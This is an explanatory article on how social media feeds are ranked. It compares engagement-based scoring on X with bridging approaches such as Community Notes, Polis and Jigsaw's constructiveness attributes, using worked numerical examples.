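# Ranking systems that promote constructive discussion as an alternative to heavy moderation

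## How feeds are ranked and why moderation poses a dilemma

Social media platforms hold far more posts than anyone could read, so each platform uses an algorithm, called a ranker, to choose which posts a user sees and in what order. A very simple ranker produces a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) rely mainly on engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. Some researchers and platforms have built rankers that instead favour posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of, or posts that show reasoning, curiosity and respect. Supporters of these rankers hope to make online argument less hostile without deleting large amounts of speech.

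### From candidate posts to a feed

X is the best-documented case. It was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). It has released more code since.

When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the system finds by modelling the user's interests and past interactions. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that X has flagged as unsafe. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking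 its author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post. The ranker combines them into one score and sorts the posts by it. In the August version, the system keeps the top 50 posts and shows the user 35 of them.

The combining step is a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here each *p* is the predicted probability of one reaction, each *w* is the weight the platform gives that reaction, and *S* is the post's score. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities are forecasts of what users will do, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. A platform can change the weights easily.

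X's ranking system multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight. In 2023 the weight was 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one percentage point of reply probability counted as much as 27 points of like probability. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5. Some reactions carry negative weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Reports are so much rarer than likes that only a very large weight lets their predicted probability affect the score at all. Many people misread the −234 as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. X also keeps adjusting the weights. By early December 2026 the like weight was 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by the commentator Peter Mick.

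### How a hostile post can win

To see what the weights do, suppose a ranker uses invented weights of 1 for a like, 2 for a repost and 10 for a reply, and is ranking three candidate posts for one user.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.42 |
| An explanation of a housing bill | 12% | 4% | 2% | 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
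| An insult aimed at one party's voters | 5% | 3% | 8% | 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.91 |

The insult ranks first, although it is the post this user is least likely to like. Almost all of its score comes from the chance of a reply, and the formula does not distinguish a question from another insult. If the platform changes only the reply weight, cutting it from 10 to 1, the order reverses, with the photo scoring 0.24, the housing post 0.22 and the insult 0.19.

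A penalty for predicted reports helps some users more than others. With a weight of −50 and a 1% chance that the user reports the insult, its score drops to 0.41, just behind the photo. For a user with a 0.1% chance of reporting it and the same other probabilities, the score is 0.86 and the insult stays on top. These penalties protect people who object to hostility but do much less to limit its reach among people who enjoy it.

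Replies are an ambiguous signal. Li and Gao class them as slow, thoughtful engagement, in contrast to the one-click like, and their data from the 2024 US election give some support to this. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement with tweets that linked to credible sources, against 33.0% for tweets that linked to low-credibility ones. But in July 2026, X executive Nikita Bier complained of a reply section "feeling more like a battleground with people you don't recognize", as Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported. X responded by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between users who follow each other, assuming that a reply means something different among acquaintances.

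Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) offers better evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people value. It describes a study of 715 X users who filled in a questionnaire about their personal values. The researchers compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the "For You" feed and found that X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. This finding does not measure hostility, since a civil post can also clash with someone's values, but it does show how a ranking system can treat engagement driven by annoyance as a sign of interest.

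The effect of ranking by engagement also depends on who engages. In the experiments reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), participants with more extreme views engaged more actively with news stories, so a ranking that rewarded engagement moved extreme content higher for everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently on a real platform, but Facebook did make this design choice in 2018, when it gave active engagement more weight under the name "Meaningful Social Interactions". Reddit's r/popular feed follows a similar pattern. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) found that comment counts and recent votes were among the strongest predictors of a post staying near the top.

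### Two kinds of polarisation and how to measure them

Critics of engagement-based ranking usually say that it increases polarisation, which can be ideological or affective. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups in their policy positions. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political group. The two can change independently. For example, voters of two parties might move closer together on taxes and healthcare while disliking each other more.

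Researchers often measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. Some studies report this gap, while others report only the rating of the other party. The choice matters because the gap can shrink when people cool towards their own party, even if they feel no warmer towards the other one.

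Studies often express their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and people who used a new ranker for a month rate that party 2 degrees warmer than people who kept the old one. The effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average user of the new ranker is about as warm as someone at the 54th percentile of the comparison group, where the 50th would mean no change. Standard deviations let researchers compare surveys with different scales, but they can hide the absolute size of a change. The same 2 degrees would be 0.2 standard deviations in a sample with a standard deviation of only 10.

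### Removing, downranking and promoting

If the insult in the example is lawful, the platform can still remove it. It can also downrank the insult, showing it lower in feeds or to fewer people, or leave it alone and promote something else above it. Moderation is the enforcement of rules on content or accounts. Removal is its classic tool, but it also includes suspensions, warning labels and reduced visibility. Downranking is therefore moderation when a platform uses it to enforce a rule, and ordinary ranking when it follows from the score.

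In the example, if the platform subtracts 0.6 from the insult's score, the feed runs photo, housing post, insult. If it adds 0.6 to the housing post's score instead, the feed runs housing post, insult, photo. A user who reads only two posts sees the photo and the housing post whether the platform removes the insult or downranks it. With promotion, the same user sees the housing post and the insult but misses the friend's photo. When a platform fills 35 slots from well over a thousand candidates, a modest drop in score can keep a post from being seen, and every promotion pushes another post out. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment on X, Facebook and Reddit, included a ranker that went further and replaced political posts with others that a language model judged valuable to both average Republicans and average Democrats.

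Removal and downranking differ more for the author. A downranked post stays on the author's profile, where other people can still link to it and answer it, and the author may not know it was downranked. Narayanan observed in 2023 that platforms increasingly dealt with borderline posts by silently downranking them instead of taking them down. X's current system works partly in this way. Antipov reports that posts with certain labels, including some kinds of spam and sexual material, stay visible to the author's followers, but X stops recommending them to strangers. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that shows people such labels on their own accounts and posts. X said the purpose was to let users judge "whether a platform is limiting their reach, whether the system is fair" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*).

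### The dilemma

A platform that removes little leaves its users to cope with hostility themselves. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Rafael Jiménez Durán notes that toxic content (hate speech, harassment and offensive speech) is likely to make some people less willing to talk to others. That is also a loss of speech, though it won't appear in any record of removals. Light moderation carries commercial risks too, since advertisers have boycotted platforms over toxic speech and regulators have fined them. Platforms already had rules before they faced these pressures. The 1998 terms of service of SixDegrees.com, an early social network, closely resembled those of its successors.

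However, platforms have mixed commercial incentives to clean up their feeds. In one experiment that Jiménez Durán describes, users installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts. They engaged less with the remaining posts, saw and clicked fewer advertisements, and wrote fewer toxic posts. Other experiments have found that moderation can increase engagement. Jiménez Durán's tentative explanation is that platforms may profit by tolerating some toxicity while letting users see them punish part of it.

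Heavy moderation harms a different group, people whose legitimate posts are removed. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because most posts are not abusive, so even an accurate filter can wrongly flag many of them. In a hypothetical set of a million posts, 1% break a rule against abuse. Software that catches 90% of those posts and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest will remove 9,000 posts correctly and 19,800 by mistake. A stricter setting catches more abuse but also removes more legitimate posts. Human reviewers can correct some of the errors, but they too have to judge whether a post is sarcastic or sincere, and whether its author is abusing someone or quoting abuse they received.

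Even honest enforcement can lead to accusations of bias. If supporters of one party break a neutral rule more often than supporters of another, the platform will penalise more of them. An outsider cannot tell from the totals alone whether the rule or its enforcement was biased or the groups behaved differently. Secrecy makes the suspicion harder to answer. In the code that X released in 2025, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depended on models, services, lists or settings that X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's August 2026 release filled some of these gaps, including the weights.

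The two camps disagree partly about facts, such as how many people hostility drives away and how many posts moderators wrongly remove. They also disagree about which of these losses is worse, and better data will not resolve that.

### The proposal to change what ranking rewards

In 2022 Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed a way to ease the dilemma. The center's paper *Bridging-Based Ranking* observes that attention turns into money and power, so ranking systems help determine which politicians, journalists and entertainers succeed. If divisive content earns attention, ambitious people will produce it. Bridging-based ranking would instead reward content likely to increase understanding and trust across a divide. Ovadya argued that this could counter polarisation without increasing censorship. Chronological feeds would not achieve this, in Ovadya's view, because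 they reward whoever posts most.

Better ranking might reduce the need to remove posts in two ways. A lawful but hostile post that the ranking system doesn't promote reaches fewer people, so leaving it up does less harm. Authors may also write fewer insults if they see that insults no longer spread. The effect on authors could well be larger, but it is much harder to test, because an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers for a few weeks barely alters what authors gain from being hostile. Neither effect deals with threats, fraud or harassment by private message, and Ovadya says that bridging is no "silver bullet". Critics add that pushing lawful posts down a feed may itself be a form of censorship.

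Supporters of bridging want people who disagree about issues such as abortion or immigration to understand each other's reasons better and to trust each other enough to cooperate on other things. They do not want to end the disagreement itself, so a bridging ranker could meet their goal by lowering affective polarisation while leaving ideological polarisation unchanged.

To build a ranking system that promotes constructive discussion, engineers need a measure to replace predicted engagement. One candidate is diverse approval, which scores a post by whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Another is a constructiveness score, a software estimate of how much the text of a post shows qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and respect.

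## Ranking posts by who approves of them

A ranker allocates its readers' limited attention, and it is bridging to the extent that this allocation increases understanding and trust across a divide. Because the definition depends on effects, even a ranker designed without divides in mind can be bridging to some degree.

A ranker has to place a post before anyone can know how it will affect trust, so engineers need a signal they can compute or predict for each post, such as diverse approval. The hope is that readers take a claim more seriously when an opponent endorses it, and that authors who want approval from both sides write more accurately and insult people less. Because approval is only a stand-in for trust, researchers also have to measure attitudes, for instance with a feeling thermometer, to find out whether a ranker bridges divides. The Belfer Center paper asked platforms to measure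 how far their products divide people and to make this part of their quarterly goals.

A platform can add diverse approval to an engagement-based ranker as one more term in the weighted sum. The table below shows the three posts from the earlier example, each with an invented diverse-approval score that is added to its total with a weight of 1 or 2.

| Post | Engagement score | Diverse approval | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 2 |
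|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| An explanation of a housing bill | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| An insult aimed at one party's voters | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

The insult still ranks first with a weight of 1 but falls to last with a weight of 2. The photo then ranks first, although it has nothing to do with any divide. This kind of score cannot distinguish agreement across a dispute from the absence of a dispute, so a ranker that gives it a heavy weight may favour uncontroversial subjects.

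### The Community Notes model

The best-documented use of diverse approval is Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts that may mislead. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note under the post if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The system scores notes rather than the posts in a feed, but the same calculation could score anything that people rate.

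X infers raters' viewpoints from how they rate, so it does not need to ask about their politics. Meta's *Community Notes*, a guide to a similar system, explains the idea with three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes on football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as not helpful. Alex and Harshita therefore probably have similar views about football, and Maria's are probably different.

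Matrix factorisation makes this kind of inference for everybody at once. The ratings form a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and nearly all of it is empty. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, worked with 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, which fills fewer than one cell in 10,000. The method looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the system's original name, set out the formula:

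*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

Here *r̂* is the rating that the model predicts rater *u* will give note *n*, on a scale where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The first term, *μ*, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The rater's intercept, *i*ᵤ, is how lenient this rater is compared with others. The two factors, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, are the positions of the rater and the note on a line that represents viewpoint. Their product raises the predicted rating if both positions are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness left after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

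Streaming services and shops use the same formula to personalise recommendations. They use the product of the factors to identify which items suit a given user's tastes. Community Notes uses the product only to account for partisanship in the ratings, then scores the note by *i*ₙ, which is the same for every reader.

To fit the model, a computer starts with rough guesses for all these numbers, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and adjusts the guesses again and again to make the following total as small as possible:

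sum of (*r* − *r̂*)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part is the prediction error. The other two parts are penalties on large numbers, a technique called regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting too closely to a handful of ratings. The penalty on the intercepts, including *μ*, is five times the penalty on the factors. The model therefore attributes a note's ratings to general helpfulness only when viewpoint cannot account for them.

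The heavier penalty on the intercept keeps the score low for a note that only one side likes. Suppose that *μ* is 0.3, that all raters have average leniency, and that 20 raters who sit at +1 on the line all rate a note 1.0. The model has to account for 0.7 of extra approval. Putting all of it into the note's intercept would add a penalty of 0.15 × 0.7², or 0.0735, while putting all of it into the note's factor would add 0.03 × 0.7², or 0.0147. The smallest total penalty comes from putting about 0.58 in the factor and 0.12 in the intercept, so unanimous praise from one side gives the note a score of just 0.12. If one rater at −1 also rates the note 1.0, the score rises to about 0.67, because no position on the line can account for approval from both sides. In practice the model must also estimate that rater's position and leniency, so a single rating has less effect than it does here. The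 formula contains no explicit bonus for cross-party agreement, and the reward comes from how the model divides approval between the factor and the intercept.

In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40 and labelled it "not helpful" if the intercept was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set a high threshold because they considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X's current code uses the same penalty weights and also requires the note's factor, *f*ₙ, to be between −0.5 and 0.5. A note that leans too far to either side therefore fails even if its intercept is high. The current system also runs several variants of the model, including some for particular topics and groups of users, and requires a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.

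X also filters the raters. The 2022 version first dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, fitted the model, and gave each note a provisional label. It then compared each rater's early ratings with those labels, removed raters who matched them less than 66% of the time, and fitted the model again. To stop people from copying a known result, it counted only ratings made before a note could have received a label. It also judged raters who had written notes on the quality of those notes. Together these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues wanted to keep very poor raters from influencing the scores, but such filters can also remove careful raters who sincerely disagree with the usual outcome.

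### Two notes compared

A small example without the penalties shows how the bridging rule and a simple average can disagree. Suppose *μ* is 0.3, *i*ᵤ is 0 for everyone, and the raters fall into two camps, one at +1 and the other at −1. The model then predicts that the first camp will rate a note 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ and the second will rate it 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ. So *i*ₙ is the midpoint of the two camps' ratings minus 0.3, and *f*ₙ is half the difference between them.

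In the table, 80% of the raters belong to the first camp. Note A gets an average rating of 1.0 from the first camp and 0.0 from the second. Note B gets an average of 0.8 from the first camp and 0.7 from the second.

| Note | First camp | Second camp | Average of all raters | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Yes |

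Note A has a higher average rating across all raters, 0.80 to Note B's 0.78, because it has many supporters. But its intercept is only half of what the rule requires, and its factor is too large. Note B meets both requirements easily.

The camps are a simplification, because real raters spread out along the line and the penalties pull those with few ratings towards zero. Andreou and Sirivianos found two distinct clusters only among people who had rated at least 50 notes.

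The rule is less strict than the phrase "both sides approve" suggests, because strong approval from one camp can partly make up for doubts in the other. Suppose a note in this example gets 1.0 from the first camp and 0.45 from the second. Its intercept is 0.425 and its factor is 0.275, so it passes even though the second camp leans slightly against it.

### Popularity and exposure to the other side

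X's user guide to Community Notes describes the system as "not a popularity contest", but it was closer to one at first. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that until 28 February 2022, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said it was. Under that rule, a large enough camp could get notes published on its own. If the first camp in the example made up 85% of the raters instead of 80%, note A would reach 85% and pass, while note B would stay below 79%. Under the bridging formula, without the penalties, the size of the camps makes no difference, so note A keeps its score of 0.20 however many more supporters rate it.

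Bridging also differs from showing people more posts from the other side, because diverse approval depends on who approves of a post, whichever side its author belongs to. A ranker that uses it might show a conservative a post by another conservative, provided that progressives approved of it too. If a platform instead filled conservatives' feeds with popular progressive posts, some of those posts would be popular because they mock conservatives. Wojcik and colleagues point to earlier research in which breaking up echo chambers increased polarisation.

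A post can also earn a high score without taking a middle position. A note that flatly contradicts a politician can have a factor close to zero if the politician's supporters accept the correction. A vague compromise that neither side finds useful would get low ratings from both, and therefore a low intercept.

### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, also uses diverse approval. Participants answer a question with short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. Polis sorts people into separate groups, whereas Community Notes places them along a continuous line. Polis is the older of the two, and the designers of Community Notes drew on its methods. Taiwan has used Polis in consultations on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb.

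*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software finds the groups. It records each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0, and fills in missing votes with the average vote on the statement. It leaves out participants who voted on fewer than seven statements. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, then compresses the votes into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together. A clustering program divides the map into two, three, four and five groups in turn, and keeps the division whose groups are most tightly packed and best separated.

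For every statement, Polis then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

*P* = (1 + number of "agree" votes in the group) / (2 + number of all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate when votes are few. If three members of a group have voted and all agree, *P* is 4/5, or 0.80, rather than 1. If 30 have voted and all agree, *P* is 31/32, or about 0.97. With no votes, *P* is 0.50.

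Polis multiplies these estimates across the groups. The 2021 paper called the result group-aware consensus, and Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, call it group-informed consensus. Suppose there are two groups. One statement has estimated agreement of 0.90 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, and another has 0.65 and 0.60. Their scores are

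0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39

The second statement ranks higher, even though its highest agreement in any group is well below 0.90. If the first group contained 80% of the participants, a simple count would favour the first statement, with about 76% agreement against 64%. Multiplication gives a small group the same influence as a large one. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also means that a small group can block a proposal that nearly everyone else supports if almost all of its members reject it.

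Polis and Community Notes would agree about notes A and B, but they treat uneven support differently. Polis multiplies the support from the two camps, so the note that got 1.0 from one camp and 0.45 from the other scores 0.45, which ranks it below a note that gets 0.69 from both camps and scores about 0.48. The Community Notes formula reverses that order. It gives the uneven note an intercept of 0.425, which is high enough to pass, and the other note 0.39, which is just too low.

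The two systems also differ when one side has not yet voted. Suppose that all 30 voters in the first Polis group agree with a statement that nobody in the second group has seen. Its score is 0.97 × 0.50, or about 0.48, which is higher than the 0.39 of the statement that both groups tended to support. The Community Notes model attributes most of such one-sided praise to the raters' viewpoint and gives the note a low score. Polis reduces the problem by choosing which statement each participant sees next and giving new statements a strong boost, so a statement is less likely to remain unseen by a whole group for long.

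### Choosing and finding a divide

Someone has to choose a divide before a ranker can reward agreement across it. One option is to ask people for their party. Wojcik and colleagues mention a "bi-partisanship leaderboard", which ranked Twitter users whose posts appealed to both self-declared Democrats and self-declared Republicans. Asking for party makes the choice of divide explicit, but it misses disagreements that do not follow party lines and relies on people to state their party honestly.

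A system that infers the divide from ratings doesn't have to ask users which party they support, and it works in countries with other parties. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the Community Notes axis with separate data on ideology from 13 countries and found that it captured each country's main polarising dimension. But the designers still choose who may rate, what they rate and how many axes the model has. If people mostly rated notes on football videos, the main axis could well separate fans of rival clubs. X has kept a single axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos argue is too few.

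Agreement across one divide can also harm people on neither side of it. If left-wing and right-wing raters share a prejudice against a small minority, a post expressing it can earn a high diverse-approval score. Polis can represent up to five groups, so a minority that votes distinctively may form its own group and pull the score down, but only if it is large enough.

The divide must also exist in the data. Polis always produces at least two groups, even if the participants broadly agree, and matrix factorisation always returns an axis. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random and fitted a model with two axes, each axis still accounted for about half of the variation in the notes' positions, although neither meant anything. A better test is whether an axis helps to predict ratings that were not used to fit the model. The axes did not improve prediction on the shuffled ratings.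 On the real ratings, adding the first axis cut the typical prediction error by 18%, from 0.377 to 0.309, so Community Notes does contain a real divide.

### Getting enough ratings

Diverse approval needs ratings from both sides, and these can be slow to arrive. In the early data that Wojcik and colleagues used, half of the notes had four ratings or fewer, below the minimum of five. Extra ratings from one side do little to help a note that lacks support from the other. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) identifies another cause of delay. After adjusting for viewpoint, the model gives every rater equal influence on the estimate of a note's quality, so careless ratings count as much as careful ones. The paper proposes estimating each rater's quality as well, which would let the system decide with fewer ratings and make it harder to manipulate.

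Approval from both sides is harder to measure in an ordinary feed than in Community Notes, which asks people a direct question and records negative answers. A feed mostly collects likes, replies and shares. Someone who doesn't click "like" on a post may disapprove of it, have no opinion or have scrolled past without reading it. Posts also circulate largely among the author's followers, so many never reach enough people on the other side to show whether that side would approve. And a ranker has to place a new post before anyone has reacted to it. Some researchers therefore use language models to predict from a post's text whether both sides would approve.

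## Ranking posts by what they say or where they come from

A ranker can also score a post before anyone reacts to it, using its text, its author or the outlet behind it. For text, the standard tool has long been Perspective, a free service launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging attributes", which score a comment for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity, compassion and personal story.

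### From human ratings to a score

Each attribute has a one-sentence definition. Curiosity, for example, means trying to clarify something or asking follow-up questions to understand a person or idea better. A personal story counts if the author offers it to support a claim.

For Jigsaw's *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*, seven human raters applied such definitions to 11,973 comments that readers posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Each comment received four ratings. Constructive qualities are rare in such comments, so the team used an existing model's scores to select more of those likely to show them. This saved the raters time, but they were less likely to see styles of reasoning that the model missed. The team defended its small pool of raters by arguing that this kind of labelling takes social and cultural knowledge, and that the field puts the quantity of data before its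 quality. Still, seven people cannot represent every community's idea of respect.

Jigsaw trained a language model on these ratings and on ratings of comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and the New York Times. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which used the attributes in two of its rankers, reports that the model scores a comment with a given quality higher than one without it 96% of the time for respect, but only 87% for reasoning or curiosity.

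The simpler of the two rankers sorts posts by the plain average of six attributes: reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, personal story and affinity (a reference to shared interests or outlooks). The other ranker also subtracts negative attributes:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "bridging" is the same average of six scores. "Toxicity" averages the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. "Persuasion" averages fearmongering, stereotyping and a third value, the average of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Those last three are combined because their scores tend to rise and fall together. The formula gives a result between −1 and 1. The table applies the formula to four posts with invented values.

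| Post | Bridging | Persuasion | Toxicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse describes a short-staffed night and asks what would help | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| A warm thank-you to a local charity | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| A furious tenant explains how a landlord ignored mould | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| An insult aimed at one party's voters | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.65 |

The insult comes last by a wide margin, as the designers intend. The tenant's post, a harder case, beats the thank-you on bridging alone but scores far below it once the ranker subtracts the negative attributes. Jigsaw defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical values, so justified anger counts too. Moral outrage by itself can lower a post's score by at most 1/18, or about 0.06. The score drops further when angry wording also raises the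 scores for toxicity and insults.

*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion newsletter, 2026) answers this objection for MySky, an optional Bluesky feed with a similar score. It says that constructive does not mean polite and that "anger can be constructive". That describes the aim well, but MySky's score also marks posts down for moral outrage and toxicity, so an angry post needs reasoning or personal experience to rank well.

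The score can rank a polite post, such as the thank-you post, above a more substantive one because three of the six positive attributes (compassion, respect and affinity) measure warmth. If the thank-you post scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 on these and 0.1 on the rest, it averages 0.45. A terse but careful argument that scores 0.9 for reasoning, 0.5 for curiosity and 0.1 for everything else averages only 0.30. If a platform raised the weight of reasoning to one half and gave the other five attributes 0.1 each, the argument would lead by 0.54 to 0.31. But the classifier is less reliable at detecting reasoning than respect, so the new weights would also add more error.

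### Dialect, identity and context

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for raters allowed them to label a comment toxic if it met either half of this definition, so blunt comments that would drive nobody away could count.

Other errors affect particular groups. Hartmann and colleagues collect earlier findings that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, posts about LGBT topics and slurs that a group has reclaimed. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also often misses hatred that relies on background knowledge instead of rude words. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

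This bias against a dialect arises partly because Perspective scores each text in isolation, so the same words get the same score whether they pass between friends or strangers. Jigsaw did not publish who its toxicity raters were or exactly how they worked, so outsiders can measure the bias but cannot trace it to its source.

This evidence concerns the toxicity score, and the bridging attributes may be more or less biased. A ranker that subtracts toxicity will still have that bias. Jigsaw did publish its failure with identity terms and run a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues call this rare among commercial providers, and add that closed competitors may be no better, because nobody can inspect them. The bridging dataset marks identity terms in 698 of its comments, which gives researchers a small sample for checking this kind of bias.

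### What replaces Perspective

Perspective still works in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will remain active only until 31 December. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. It stopped taking new usage requests after February, offers no direct help with migration and names no official successor. On *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for operators of online forums, users advise one another to switch to general language models.

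The alternatives have their own faults. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, let the operator write the definition into a prompt. This is more flexible, but the results depend on who writes the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues found no classifier with both a citable version and a clear description of what it measures. Versions matter because retraining can change the scores. Jigsaw had retrained Perspective without notice, and when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

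These tools detect harmful text, so they don't replace the bridging attributes. Anyone may use Jigsaw's rated comments to build a substitute, but the public labels leave out personal story and affinity, two of the six positive attributes in the score above.

### Language models as raters

A general language model needs no training on thousands of rated comments. It needs a clear description of what to look for, and social scientists have spent decades writing such descriptions for surveys. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from a scale that measures antidemocratic attitudes in people. It has eight parts:

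- dislike of opposing partisans
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with opponents
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A ranker has to score posts instead of people, so the researchers rated how much a post would promote each of eight attitudes in its readers. They gave each attitude 1 point if the post showed no sign of it, 2 for some and 3 for a strong presence, then added the points for a total between 8 and 24. They scored dislike of opponents by checking for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration, giving a post 1 point if it had neither feature, 2 if it had one and 3 if it had both.

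Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts in this way and agreed closely. The team then turned the same instructions into prompts for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, refined them on 205 of the posts, and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranker places posts with high totals lower in the feed.

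The correlation shows that a language model can largely copy the two coders, but finding out whether the coders were right about a post's effect on readers takes an experiment. The coding rules also repeat the problem with anger, since an emotional plea without any name-calling still gets 2 points for partisan dislike. Adding up the scores treats all eight parts as equally serious, so a post that strongly supports violence but shows no other attitude totals 10 and ranks above a post with mild signs of three attitudes, which totals 11. Jia and colleagues expect others to refine the rules. They also argue that existing feeds already encode values, such as time spent on the platform, and that a written scale at least makes the values explicit and adjustable.

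Language models can also estimate missing ratings. The Diverse Approval ranker in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post qualified if both predictions were at least 3, and its score was the lower of the two. This is stricter than the multiplication that Polis uses. A post with predictions of 5 and 2 has a larger product (10) than a post with two 3s (9), but only the second qualifies.

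This method can score a new post immediately because it uses the model's picture of an average partisan instead of approval from real Republicans and Democrats. That picture could be outdated or a caricature. The team did not systematically validate the scorer, so the evidence for its accuracy is weaker than for the model of antidemocratic attitudes.

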